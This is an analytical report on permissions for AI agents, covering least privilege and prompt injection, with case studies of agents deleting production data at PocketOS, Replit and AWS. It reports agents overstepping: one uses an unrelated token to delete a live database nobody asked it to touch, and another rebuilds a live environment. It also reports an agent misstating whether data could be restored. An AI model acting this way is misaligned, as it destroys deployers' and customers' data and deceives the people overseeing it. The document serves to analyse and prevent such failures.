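# Reliability versus autonomy in deployed AI agents: permissions, dependability and liability

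## Agents, credentials and the cost of narrow permissions

An AI agent is an AI model that performs tasks by choosing and taking actions through software tools. A chatbot can explain how to chase an unpaid invoice, while an agent with access to the accounts and the email system can find the invoice, write to the customer and update the record. The same access also lets it write to the wrong customer or wipe the record, because permission to change data is usually enough to damage it. Companies therefore have to decide how much access to give their agents. Narrower access limits the damage from an agent's worst error, but it also means the agent can finish less work without help.

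A developer builds the model or the agent product, and these may come from different companies. A deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the deployer as the organisation that picks the model and tools, sets the policies, grants access and takes on operational responsibility. So the deployer decides what the agent can reach, while the developer has most of the influence over how often it goes wrong. Much depends on whether a more dependable agent can make up for looser permissions, and on who pays when an agent does harm anyway.

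### From a request to a change in the outside world

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, trace one request through a typical agent. A user asks it to "document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet." An ordinary program, the runtime, combines this request with standing instructions, relevant details from memory (such as where the user lives) and descriptions of the available tools, then sends the combined text to the model. The model responds with more text, in this case a structured line that names the weather tool and the location to look up.

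The model cannot contact anything by itself. The runtime reads the structured line, calls the weather service, adds the answer to the text and passes it all back to the model. The model then produces a second call, to the spreadsheet tool, with the forecast figures filled in. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

Nobody wrote that sequence down in advance. Many agents come with "skills", written descriptions of how to do a job, but Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. This flexibility is much of what makes agents useful, but it also means that a deployer cannot read the steps beforehand to see what the program will do, as it could with a payroll script.

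An agent acts on the outside world through tool calls. To write to a spreadsheet in an online account, the runtime sends the service that stores it a request and a credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system). If the credential covers the action, the service carries it out. The service has no access to the conversation, so it cannot tell whether the user wanted the change, the model misread the request, or a stranger's text prompted it. Surapani and colleagues build their review around this gap. The user who asked, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be separate, so a valid credential is weak evidence that the right person authorised a particular action.

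Deployers also write instructions for their agents, such as "never delete files". Those instructions are part of the text that the model reads, and Pirch and colleagues point out that they guide the model without enforcing anything, since later text can override them. A credential that does not cover deletion stops a deletion whatever the model has read. (A deployer can also require an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it.)

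### Scope, lifetime and blast radius

Programs that needed access to someone's account used to ask for the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, lists the problems this caused, beginning with applications having to store the owner's password, typically in readable form. OAuth replaces the password with an access token that has its own scope and lifetime.

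A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it allows, such as reading but not editing the files in a particular folder. Its lifetime is how long it works. The IETF's January 2025 security guidance recommends giving tokens only the privileges needed for the use at hand, limited to named resources and actions, and requires the receiving server to check every request against those limits. For agents, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, suggests credentials that expire after 15 to 60 minutes.

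Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one wrong action could damage, given the access granted. The AWS list of bad habits includes giving an agent the permission `s3:*`, which covers every operation on Amazon's file storage service. An agent that only needs to read a folder of sales reports could then delete the reports, and unless the permission is also limited to particular folders, it could delete everything else the company stores there.

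A 15-minute expiry time limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. It does little about the agent's own errors, because the agent can delete data in a second or so while the token is still valid. Only a narrow scope, which restricts the actions the token allows, helps prevent those errors.

An agent's combined permissions can also allow more damage than any single permission would. Microsoft's security advice from July 2026 describes an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk by itself, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions that no one approved as a whole.

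### Least privilege, and why companies settled for job roles

The idea that access should match need is about as old as shared computers. Security engineers still use the version in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), called least privilege, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder mainly wanted to limit the damage from an accident or error, and they added that least privilege leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. It was one of eight design principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. It can conflict with another of the eight, that protection should be easy enough for people to apply routinely.

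Applied strictly, least privilege requires someone to work out what each person needs on each system and keep that record up to date. *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control* (1995), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called this "often difficult or costly" in the less precisely controlled systems of the time. It proposed attaching permissions to jobs instead. In a hospital, the role of doctor might include performing diagnoses, prescribing medication and ordering laboratory tests, and the administrator would give each new doctor that role rather than a list of separate rights. According to NIST, this is attractive because roles stay fairly stable, while users and permissions are numerous and change quickly.

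Companies adopted role-based access control slowly at first, then in large numbers. *Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control* (NIST, 2010), a study by the research institute RTI International, estimated that at organisations with more than 500 employees, roles governed at least some permissions for just under 4% of users in 1995, 41% in 2009 and a little over half by the end of 2010. The average organisation spent about $241 per employee on the change, mostly on staff time to design the roles and map people to them.

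A role fits a job only roughly, and the same study conceded that strict least privilege "may be too costly to implement in practice". An organisation therefore has to either over-grant, giving permissions that the work does not need, or under-grant, withholding permissions that it does. The study's figures for a hypothetical financial firm of 10,000 people give a sense of what under-granting costs. Roles saved the firm about $24,000 a year in IT labour and about $298,000 a year in time that new or newly transferred staff would have spent waiting for permissions. (The largest saving, about $1.1 million, came from easier upkeep and auditing of the access rules.) These estimates come from a survey of managers and count only the waiting that roles removed, so the full cost of missing permissions was presumably higher. Under-granting also weakens security, because people who cannot get the access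 they need borrow a colleague's account, and the records then no longer show who did what.

Granting too many permissions causes harm less often than granting too few, but the costs can be enormous. NIST gives the example of the French bank Société Générale, which lost €4.9 billion after a trader's combination of permissions allowed him to create fictitious trades.

Permissions also tend to grow if left alone. NIST observed that employees ask for access they lack but rarely ask to have access removed. Microsoft describes the same pattern with agents. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick. When the agent's job expands from finding problems to fixing them, the team adds a wide editing permission instead of rethinking the role. AWS also warns against widening an agent's access after each error message and never revoking it. Both companies sell the access controls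 they recommend, but the pattern they describe matches what NIST found among employees more than a decade earlier.

Job roles may suit agents less well than they suit people. A doctor's role has to cover everything a doctor might do in a year, but an agent often works on one task for a few minutes and doesn't need most of the permissions in a job-sized role. Software can also issue a new, narrow token for each task, which no administrator in 1995 could have done by hand for every employee. Microsoft accordingly advises deployers to build agents' roles around small units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", instead of around teams. Someone or something still has to do the laborious part, which is working out what each task needs.

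### Mistakes, overstepping and prompt injection

An agent can make a mistake while trying to do what the user asked, such as running a clean-up command on the live database when the user meant the test copy.

An agent can also overstep by taking an action the user never asked for because the action seems to serve the goal. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that tries to help by automating a repair but changes or deletes something it should have left alone. Errors and overstepping may not decline together as models improve. A more capable model probably confuses two databases less often, but it is also better at finding unusual ways to reach a goal, and some of these affect things the user would have wanted left alone.

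In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that an agent will read, to make it follow their instructions instead of the user's. The standard example is an agent asked to summarise an email inbox, which may contain a message with an instruction to forward the others to an outside address. The attack works because the model receives everything as one stream of text. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agent systems (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four combine trusted and untrusted material in the text they give the model.

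Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory and let it write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer learned the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory, and entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

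Every check had worked as designed. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. A program tricked in this way into misusing its own authority is called a confused deputy. Hardy's solution was the capability, a kind of ticket that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so could not have made the compiler write to it.

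Least privilege alone would have mostly solved the problem. If the compiler had been allowed to write only to the statistics file, it could not have changed the billing file, although a customer could still have tricked it into spoiling the statistics. Much the same holds for agents. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a version of the confused deputy, in which text from an untrusted source gets the agent to act with the authority of the user who started the task. Narrow permissions do not prevent this, but they limit what an attacker can do with that authority. They also limit the harm from an agent's mistakes and overstepping, because a server will refuse a request outside those permissions regardless of why the agent made it.

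### The trade-off as arithmetic

Let p be the chance that the agent attempts something destructive during a given task, for any of the reasons above. Let Lb be the average loss from such an attempt when the agent has broad access, and Ln the average loss when it has narrow access, which is smaller but seldom zero. Narrow access also blocks some legitimate work. Let b be the share of tasks it blocks, and c the loss from each blocked task in staff time and delay.

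Broad access then costs p × Lb per task on average, and narrow access costs p × Ln + b × c. Broad access pays only if

**p × (Lb − Ln) < b × c**

The left side is the extra damage to expect from broad access, and the right side is the work lost to restriction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a destructive error costs $500,000 under broad access and $5,000 under narrow access, and that narrow access blocks 20% of tasks at $30 each. (At the $54.62 an hour that NIST used as the average cost of an employee in 2009, $30 is about half an hour of someone's time.) Narrow access then costs 0.2 × $30, or $6 per task, while broad access adds $495,000 to the loss from each error. Broad access is therefore cheaper only if destructive errors occur in fewer than about 1 in 82,500 tasks ($495,000 ÷ $6). At 1 in 10,000, broad access would add $49.50 of expected damage per task to save $6.

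The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If good backups cut the loss under broad access to $50,000, the threshold becomes 1 in 7,500. If each blocked task costs $300, perhaps because a customer is waiting, it is 1 in 8,250. If better-fitted permissions block only 2% of tasks, the threshold for broad access is much stricter, at 1 in 825,000.

It is often more useful for a deployer to do this calculation for one permission at a time. Suppose that withholding the right to delete would block one task in 200, and that deletion accounts for $400,000 of the possible loss. Granting that right would pay only if destructive deletions happened in fewer than about 1 in 2.7 million tasks. Many deployers could probably withhold a few such rights at almost no cost and grant the rest fairly freely.

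When a deployer narrows permissions, it replaces Lb with Ln in the formula but incurs b × c. A developer can lower p by making the agent more reliable, meaning more consistent and predictable as well as more successful on average, ideally with no loss of useful work. In principle, a low enough p makes restriction unnecessary.

The deployer sets the permissions but is usually badly placed to measure p, on which that choice depends. If errors are independent, a deployer would need roughly 250,000 consecutive tasks without a destructive error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 82,500. At 100 tasks a day, that would take almost seven years, and the developer will have replaced the model many times by then. A developer with thousands of customers could see that many tasks within days, provided that the customers report what went wrong.

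The formula also leaves things out, and most of the omissions make broad access look better than it is. One omission is that many errors may happen at once. If a company runs 200 copies of an agent on the same model, they all share the same weaknesses, and one planted instruction in a shared document could set off many of them in an afternoon. The average loss per task would stay the same if the losses simply added up, but often they don't. Losing a database and its backup within the same hour, for example, costs far more than losing each at a different time.

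Suppose that $400,000 of the $500,000 loss falls on the deployer's customers and nobody makes the deployer pay for it. The deployer's extra loss is now $95,000, so broad access looks worthwhile to it once errors are rarer than about 1 in 15,800. At an actual rate of 1 in 50,000, the deployer saves $6 per task and takes on $1.90 of expected damage, while its customers bear another $8. Broad access therefore loses money overall, but the deployer has no financial reason to notice. Liability rules can change this by making someone account for the other $400,000.

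Finally, the formula requires a price for every loss. Half a million dollars may be fair for a database that staff can rebuild in a few weeks, but medical records that an agent has sent to a stranger are much harder to price, since no payment makes them private again. Even when the price is clear, an average can mislead. A large company that will run millions of tasks can reasonably treat a 1 in 82,500 chance of losing $495,000 as a certain cost of $6. A firm with $200,000 in the bank cannot, because a single such error would close it before the savings on other tasks could accumulate.

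## An over-broad token and a deleted database: PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one those firms relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

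Both companies published accounts of the loss. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* a day later. Within days, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab followed with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway confirms the deletion request, the scope of the token used to make it and the later recovery of the data. Crane is the only source for most of what happened on PocketOS's side, including the agent's task and the rules it worked under.

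The database was probably deleted on Friday, 24 April, though reports disagree. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane, writing that Saturday, said the loss happened the previous afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The entry for *Jer Crane* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also gives 24 April.

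### From a staging task to the production database

According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

If the agent had stopped to ask, Crane could have said no and lost only a minute or two. The agent overstepped, and the developers had some warning that it might. The news site American Bazaar, summarising Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, reported that the model sometimes found and used other people's access tokens.

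The agent needed a token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach its services. Crane says he did not know it could do anything else. The token had account-wide scope, which Abdelwahab describes as the maximum access possible.

The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway commands. The request contained the token, the operation name `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which Crane says took nine seconds.

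PocketOS kept staging and production apart, but the account token worked in both. Separate environments give little protection when an agent in one can read a credential for the other. PocketOS could have kept the token on a different machine or put production under a different account. Keeping the token out of reach would have blocked no work, because the staging agent had no legitimate use for it, so under the earlier formula the precaution had almost no downside.

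It is less clear that a narrower token would have helped. Crane claims that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. He was right about operations, but Railway's *Public API Reference*, as it stood in January 2026, already described a project token that worked in only one environment of one project. A token limited to staging could not have authorised a request to production.

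But Crane wanted a token for managing domains, presumably those of his live services, so it would have had to work in production. Customers can create three types of token in Railway's dashboard, and even in December 2026 Railway's *Public API* listed none that could change domains but not delete volumes. The narrowest token that did Crane's job would probably have allowed the deletion too, since a deployer can only choose among the scopes that a service offers.

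### The missing delay and the missing backups

When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data, during which the customer could cancel. Deletions through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out valid commands right away.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have given him plenty of time to reverse the deletion. Delay is a cheap precaution, because the server still accepts every request and so little legitimate work stops. It also works whatever the reason for the error. (It does nothing about data that an agent has sent to an outsider.)

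The backups were deleted with the database because Railway stored a volume's backups in the same volume. Railway had disclosed this in its documentation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Long before the incident, a customer, tlonny, had asked on Railway's forum how to guard against accidentally wiping production and its backups (*Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*).

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. A nightly backup stored with a different company would have limited the data loss to a day at most.

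On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for events like hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He adds that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the interface, but does not say which copy Railway restored.

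PocketOS and its customers lost a weekend, but the three months of records were recovered. Crane could not have known on the Saturday that they would be, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not thim whether recovery was possible. A deployer estimating its possible losses before granting access should probably count only the backups it knows about and can restore itself.

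Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as deletions made in the dashboard. A reply to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirmed the change. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer what each token can access. By August it was telling users to "Choose the narrowest token that does the job".

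A gap apparently remains, because the 48 hours apply to deleted volumes but not wiped ones. A customer, muckenhammer-create (2026), learned this in May after replacing a volume by accident, in *Production Data Loss*. In August Railway still warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and advised customers to export separate copies of their databases.

### Crane and his critics

Crane blames his suppliers and lists no failures by PocketOS. Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" to stop commands that could damage production systems, and Crane had been running an expensive flagship model with explicit safety rules in the project's settings. He argues that Railway let one request destroy a production volume without confirmation, stored the backups beside the data and issued tokens with far too many permissions. Railway had also been promoting a service that connects AI agents to its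 platform the day before the loss.

Many others blamed Crane or PocketOS. Baba Aissa's (2026) article for the French technology site Numerama, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reported that online opinion had gone against Crane. A user on Railway's forum wrote that others should be fine if they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* faulted PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. That does not quite match Crane's account, in which the agent was working in staging and reached production only through the stray token.

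The critics have a good case that PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach and stored a recent copy of its data elsewhere, both with little effort or expense. Railway's documentation also stated that an account token gives access to all of a customer's resources.

On the token, though, Railway concedes a lot to Crane. Abdelwahab writes that a suitable scope existed but that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick", and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed. (Given what a domain token had to do, even "a suitable scope existed" looks generous to Railway.)

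Crane's complaint against Cursor is harder to assess because he does not describe how he had set up the guardrails, and Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic. The agent sent its request with `curl`, a program for contacting web services, so a filter looking for commands that delete files might well have missed it. PocketOS, Railway and the developers could each have prevented the loss alone, which makes it harder to decide who should bear it, a question this report takes up later.

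### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", and many headlines called it a confession.

A language model produces a reply like this as it does any other text, by continuing the text it has been given. Here that was a log of the deletion, a set of safety rules and a question from a customer who had just lost his database. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation whatever process led to the deletion. Parts of it may still be accurate. A reader could use the log to check, for instance, that nobody had asked for a deletion, but not to confirm that the agent "guessed" or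 to learn why it picked deletion over some other fix.

The suggestion that staging and production shared a volume needs the same caution, because it comes from the generated reply and neither Crane nor Railway confirms it. If the two environments did share a volume, even a token limited to staging might have been enough to delete it, which would further weaken the case for narrower tokens.

The reply also quotes the rule the agent supposedly broke, which prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. Most people would see that the rule's purpose covers the deletion too, but the reader of a written rule has to extend it to cases it does not list.

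### Instructions and permissions

The best-known earlier case involved Replit, a company whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, was using it to build an application. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and told the agent so in writing, but it deleted the live database anyway. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, repeats Lemkin's report that the agent then tried to cover this up. Lemkin said the agent had wrongly told him the data could not be restored, but a false statement alone doesn't establish that it intended to hide anything.

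Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the model and did not change its access to the database. Enforcing the freeze would have required replacing the agent's database credential with a read-only one until the freeze ended. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, a technical barrier instead of an instruction.

An instruction lowers p, the chance of a destructive attempt in the earlier formula, by an amount nobody can state in advance. Instructions are still worth writing, especially for distinctions that no credential can express, such as "delete old drafts unless a client is still using them". Crane, whose post calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing", wants enforcement built into tokens and the services that receive requests.

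Cursor markets its Plan Mode as limiting the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane quotes a Cursor employee who acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands despite a user's order, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A restriction inside the agent product can fail if the product has a bug, but a limit on the credential still holds because the outside service applies it.

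### Later losses with newer models

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, and several users soon reported deletions. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the model damaged the live database of Bruno Lemos, a Brazilian developer, by running destructive tests on it, and that the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac.

These reports are better supported than most because the developer looked into them. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux confirmed "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. The model would try to create a temporary folder by redirecting HOME, a setting that points to the user's personal folder, and then delete the personal folder by mistake. This happened mostly when users had turned on full access and were running the agent without a sandbox, which restricts the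 files a command can touch.

Later that month, Claude Opus 5 wiped the database of a developer's personal website. The only source is the developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands. One command used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure. Prisma needs a spare "shadow" database that it can wipe and rebuild, but the agent gave it the live database's address instead, and Prisma reset all 22 tables. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other copies.

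In September another developer said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the developer had asked the agent to update a copy of a project on a Windows computer, and the agent wrote a script to clear out the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them and deleted the original files. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old copy.

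The script also damaged the project's version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and the developer has since deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. A sandbox that confined changes to the duplicate would probably have prevented the damage, but Claude Code's built-in sandbox needs an additional Linux component to run on Windows.

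All of these look like mistakes in which an agent with permission to make changes or deletions changed or deleted the wrong thing. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, found a credential that nobody had given it for the task. These cases are too few, and mostly told by the people who lost data, to show that newer models overstep less, but they do show that newer models still make destructive mistakes when they have the access. More reports followed, including Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* in November.

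One widely shared story about an AI agent deleting data probably describes an ordinary accident. In October the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, from the production company's server. The claim spread through articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and found human error and no AI involvement. A backup had also failed, so the production company had to recut the series from the raw footage, and TV4 moved the premiere from November into 2027.

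### Why incident reports give no failure rate

Incident reports can't show how often agents fail, because that requires knowing the number of both failures and attempts. Nobody publishes how many comparable tasks agents carry out. The number of failures is also uncertain, because a founder with an angry audience may post about a loss that a company worried about its customers would keep quiet.

Suppose that ten losses become public in a year in which agents perform a billion tasks with broad access. The apparent rate is one loss per 100 million tasks. If only one loss in a thousand becomes public, the real rate is 1 in 100,000. If agents also performed only 500 million tasks, it is 1 in 50,000. In the previous section's invented example, broad access was the better choice only when destructive errors were rarer than about 1 in 82,500, so the same ten reports are compatible with either choice.

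Incident databases do not fix this. The AI Incident Database groups similar cases under the first one reported, so an entry can cover one loss or many. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is an AI-written summary of press coverage. It describes incidents that "affected users globally", while OpenAI confirmed a handful of reports. More reports in a later year could also mean that more people were using agents.

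Incident reports also omit most of the attempts that permissions stopped. If the PocketOS agent had found a read-only token, Railway's server would have returned an error, and Crane would have had no deletion to post about. The number of published losses therefore depends both on how often agents attempt something destructive and on how often deployers give them the access to succeed. Separating the two would require counting refused requests and uneventful tasks as well, and developers, deployers and hosting companies hold most of those records.

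## An agent with its operator's permissions: the AWS interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost the use of Cost Explorer, which shows them their spending. An AWS engineer had been using Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon both uses and sells. Kiro was already working with its operator's permissions, which turned out to be too broad, whereas the PocketOS agent had to find a stray token before it could do any damage.

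The *Financial Times* (FT) made the story public on 20 February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. AWS had written an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore have only those four people's account and Amazon's replies.

### Two accounts of one interruption

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the FT's account. Engineers let Kiro make some changes, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. An environment is the servers, software and settings that a service runs on. Rebuilding one from scratch is an ordinary repair that may inconvenience nobody in a test copy, but customers of a live service have to wait until the rebuild is finished.

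The FT's sources added that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected". Amazon says the event affected only Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions (groups of data centres), and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It calls the event brief but gives no duration. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objects that Cost Explorer went down for all of mainland China, where AWS has two regions. Both accounts could be right if Cost Explorer runs from one of those regions and serves the two. Either way, the harm was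 small because customers' own servers and databases kept running.

Amazon's account and the FT's overlap more than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon acknowledged that AI tools were involved, though it called this "a coincidence", and the FT's sources also described excessive permissions. Neither account supports the machine-written summary in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), which says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes". The engineer's role authorised the changes because its permissions were too broad.

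Whether there was a second incident is harder to settle. A senior AWS employee told the FT of "at least two production outages", and other employees confirmed one involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder also reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and in its statement to The Decoder, AWS mentions safeguards added "following these events", in the plural. Probably something did go wrong with Q Developer, but not in a service that AWS's customers use.

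### An access failure or an AI failure?

Amazon is right that the role was a cause. If the role had not allowed anyone to delete the environment, AWS's servers would have rejected the request. But if the FT's sources are right, Kiro's choice was also necessary for the interruption. If the agent had made a smaller repair, the excess permission would have done no harm that day. The lack of a second approval may have been necessary too, if a reviewer would have objected. Showing that one of these causes was necessary does not rule out the others.

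Amazon's main argument is that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". The role's permissions did allow that, but the argument omits how often each would cause the issue, which is p in the earlier formula. Suppose that an experienced engineer would delete a live environment in 1 repair in 10,000 and an agent in 1 in 500. With the same role, the agent would cause the outage 20 times as often. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That claim would support its position, but Amazon has published no figures for it.

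Companies also rely on engineers' judgement when they set permissions. An overly broad role may do little harm for years because the people who hold it know which parts of the system to leave alone. A company that gives the same role to an agent assumes that the agent will leave those parts alone too.

In Amazon's other defence, AWS told CRN that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, and that users configure what it may do. So the engineer presumably either approved the deletion or had told Kiro to proceed without asking, and Amazon does not say which. Approving it would be fairly ordinary user error, but if Kiro went ahead without asking, no person considered that deletion. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention" suggests that Kiro did not ask.

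If access was the problem, the deployer should narrow the role. If the agent's choice was the problem, the developer should make Kiro less likely to destroy live environments, perhaps by having it ask about deletions even when the user has turned other prompts off. Amazon was both developer and deployer here, so it could do both. But it also sells Kiro, and by the same reasoning a customer who suffered a similar outage would be told that the error was its own. (The section on Air Canada's chatbot takes up what courts make of such arguments.)

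Blaming the engineer is also somewhat unfair, because Amazon was pressing its staff to use the tool. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use.

### Approval by a second person

AWS responded with staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack points out that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The phrase could also mean either that a colleague reviews each grant of access or that a colleague reviews each change. Someone reviewing grants might notice that a role is too broad but would not see what the agent later does with it, whereas someone reviewing changes could stop a deletion that the role allows.

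Reviewing every change is expensive. Suppose that a review takes 15 minutes, or about $14 at the earlier figure of $54.62 an hour, and catches half of all destructive changes. If each destructive change would cost $500,000, review saves more than it costs when more than about 1 in 18,000 changes is destructive. For a minor service where the loss would be $20,000, the threshold is about 1 in 730. It therefore makes sense to require a second person's review only for a few dangerous systems or actions.

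Agents make the staffing problem worse because they can produce changes faster than people can read them. Reviewing 1,000 changes a day at 15 minutes each would occupy about 31 people full-time. Quinn complains that Amazon's remedy depends on the people it has been laying off by the thousands.

Amazon's retail website, which is separate from AWS, had a series of outages in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor and that someone later deleted the reference. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems let an engineering team's error have "broader impact than it should have". According to Quinn's summary, an engineer in that incident followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from outdated internal documentation. The error got through even though there was already a person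 between the AI and the live system. A reviewer who consults the same documentation or the same tool may well approve the same mistake.

Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset", according to internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised. Engineers working on 335 critical retail systems had to get two reviews before deploying a change.

### Working under the engineer's login

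Peer review does not change whose permissions the agent uses. In the simplest arrangement, which AWS apparently had, the agent uses the login of the engineer running it, so every command it issues reaches the service with that engineer's credentials.

Letting an agent use an engineer's permissions takes no extra work to set up, which probably explains much of its popularity. However, the agent can then do everything the engineer can. The service's log records the engineer's name whether the engineer or the agent sent a command, so an investigator has to work out who sent it from other records, if any exist. If the agent misbehaves, a security team can cancel the engineer's login, but this also locks out the person best placed to repair the damage.

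### Giving the agent its own identity

The main alternative is to treat the agent more like a member of staff. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Satya Nadella (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, argues that companies have decades of experience in controlling powerful insiders and should apply it to AI models. His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised"; he does not assume that models are malicious. He wants companies to limit what a model can reach, log what it does, and keep these controls outside the model, where it cannot bypass them. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. In Sydney that November, he said that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, according to Neely (2026) in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*.

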